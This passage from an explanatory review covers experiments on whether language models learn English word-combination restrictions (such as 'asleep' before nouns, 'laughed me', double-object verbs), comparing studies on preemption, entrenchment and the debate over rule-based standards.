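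The third experiment tested verbs. English speakers say "sold her sister the document" but avoid "pulled her sister the document", because verbs of moving something along are not normally used in the double-object pattern. The models first read four sentences showing that "blesp" meant something like selling or that "brulm" meant something like transporting. They then chose between "Sarah brulmed her sister the document" and "Sarah brulmed the document to her sister". GPT-5.4 chose the double-object pattern for 32.5% of the selling verbs and 20% of the transporting verbs, and GPT-4o-mini for 35% and 12.5%. These differences are smaller than those for real verbs but in the right direction. The other models showed little or no difference. DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the double-object pattern exactly half the time for every kind of verb, as a model would if it always picked the first option.

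Bonial and colleagues don't count this experiment as a test of preemption proper, because the verbs' meanings might explain why they resist the pattern. Those meanings may also be why two models generalised to the new verbs. The restriction on "asleep", by contrast, has no clear basis in meaning and comes from the word's origin as a prepositional phrase.

Bonial and colleagues argue that models coerce but do not preempt because a text contains no record of the combinations that speakers avoided, and predicting the next word gives no direct signal about them. This explanation can't be complete. When training raises the probability of the word that occurred, it lowers the probabilities of the alternatives, so each "sleeping cat" slightly reduces the probability of "asleep" in that position. The models did learn to avoid "the asleep cat", but they failed to extend the restriction to a new adjective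 that they hadn't seen in either position.

### Does a rival form teach a model what to avoid?

People seem to learn from rival forms. English speakers say "Tom made me laugh" but not "Tom laughed me", and preemption attributes their avoidance of the second to their frequent experience of the first. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, cite five studies of people learning artificial languages, and all five supported preemption. To test whether rival forms have the same effect on a network, researchers must control what it reads. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) did this with verbs such as "laugh" in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*.

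They trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs ("go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile"), they made two versions of the corpus. For "laugh", one version lacked the sentences with the rival form, in which someone makes someone else laugh, and the other lacked the same number of other sentences with "laugh". Both versions contained the verb equally often, so entrenchment predicts no difference between the networks trained on them. If the rival form has a special role, the networks trained without it should give "Tom laughed me" a higher probability than the other networks do.

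For most of the verbs, the reverse happened. Removing "made me laugh" made "Tom laughed me" less probable. Wang, Shi and Misra suggest that the networks learned from verbs such as "boil" that the two patterns are related, since people say both "boil the water" and "make the water boil". Evidence for one pattern would then also support the other. To check this, they measured the probabilities before and after the network read a sentence like "made me laugh", and found that the two patterns tended to become more or less probable together.

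Removing all 7,452 sentences of this type, for every verb, did produce the effect that preemption predicts, but it was weak. Most of the effect remained when the researchers kept the sentences with verbs like "boil", so it probably came largely from removing the sentences with verbs that resist the "laughed me" pattern.

The results for single verbs depend on very little evidence. The corpus contains only 15 sentences in which someone makes someone smile and 31 with "sneeze". The effect for these two verbs reversed when the researchers repeated the experiment with words split into pieces and their endings left on. Removing 15 sentences from about five million utterances may be too small a change to have a stable effect.

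Guo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They measured how much less probable unusual forms such as "donated the library the books" were than usual ones such as "donated the books to the library", testing 120 verb-construction pairs in 14 models. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the difference averaged 2.36 bits per word for verbs with one dominant rival form and 0.91 bits for equally common verbs without one. When they gave a trained GPT-2 more examples, tripling the frequency of the usual form increased the difference by 0.73 bits, while tripling that of the unusual form reduced it by only 0.29 bits.

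Wang, Shi and Misra object that this measure includes the surprisal of the rival form. Suppose the unusual sentence has a surprisal of 10 bits and the usual one 8, and further training on the usual form reduces the usual sentence's surprisal to 7. The difference rises from 2 bits to 3, although the unusual sentence is no less probable. When Wang and colleagues applied Guo and colleagues' measure to their own networks, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption, even though removing the rival form had made the unusual sentence less probable. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their further training does not reproduce how a model first learns a restriction, and that the existing imbalance between the two forms might explain part of the asymmetry.

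Bonial and colleagues tested whether large models apply a known restriction to an unfamiliar word, while Wang, Shi and Misra tested whether exposure to a rival form creates a restriction on a familiar one. These are different steps, so the findings do not conflict. A model could fail at both, as these results suggest, or at only one. Wang, Shi and Misra's networks showed a weak effect across verbs, but it concerned words that had already appeared many times in their training data, so it does not predict that a model will avoid "the asneld cat".

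In an earlier study by Misra and Kim, networks saw a new verb once in a related sentence and then extended or withheld a pattern. That setup is closer to how people experience preemption. Boyd and Goldberg found that people more strongly avoided putting a new adjective before a noun after hearing it once or twice in the alternative position. Bonial and colleagues gave the models no such exposure, so their experiment does not show whether a model would learn from it.

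### Are rules the right standard?

Many tests with invented words assume that a competent speaker applies a rule without exception. This standard is based on people's ability to use and understand new combinations immediately. A person who learns that "simony" is a colour and "blurk" a kind of object knows what "a simony blurk" is. Weissweiler and colleagues, who reject the standard, say that influential thinkers such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could never be suitable models of human thought because they lack rules. Researchers who test models with invented verbs argue similarly that anyone who learns "dax" can understand "dax twice", so a model that fails to do so has not learned how words combine.

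This view still has many supporters. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a survey of 79 language technology researchers, in which 87% thought that language models were not good enough at combining meanings systematically and 39% thought that the models would need explicit symbolic rules.

Weissweiler and colleagues reply that people's language does not follow strict rules either. "Think twice" means to hesitate, green tea is more yellow than green, and a rule that combined any verb of telling with the double-object pattern would produce "Explain him the problem". They therefore regard models' failures to follow strict rules as a possible feature. As an example of how the standard can distort a result, they cite a study that found poor agreement between models' judgements of sentences and fixed labels of "acceptable" and "unacceptable". When other researchers compared graded scores from the models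 with human judgements of the same sentences, the correlation was strong.

Defenders of rules can answer that most of these examples involve meaning or fixed expressions, which they would assign to stored exceptions. The examples do not show that people form the plural of "wug" by anything other than a rule. For some patterns, people also behave as a rule predicts. In the study by Hofmann and colleagues, a majority of speakers chose "-ity" for each of the 50 invented adjectives in "-able" and "-ness" for each of the 50 in "-ish". When GPT-J chose "-ness" after "-able", it differed from most speakers, so the flexibility of language does not excuse the mistake. Weissweiler and colleagues accept rule-like constructions as an extreme case, so their view allows for patterns this regular.

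Researchers can compare a model's choices with people's on the same invented words without first settling the dispute. People put ordinary invented adjectives before the noun 88% of the time, but did so only 62% of the time with invented adjectives like "asleep". Under a strict rule against putting the "asleep" kind before a noun, people would fail. GPT-5.4 put the ordinary kind before the noun 65% of the time and the "asleep" kind 75% of the time, so it lacked the contrast that people make. A comparison on the "asleep" kind alone would miss this, because there GPT-5.4 seems only slightly worse than people.
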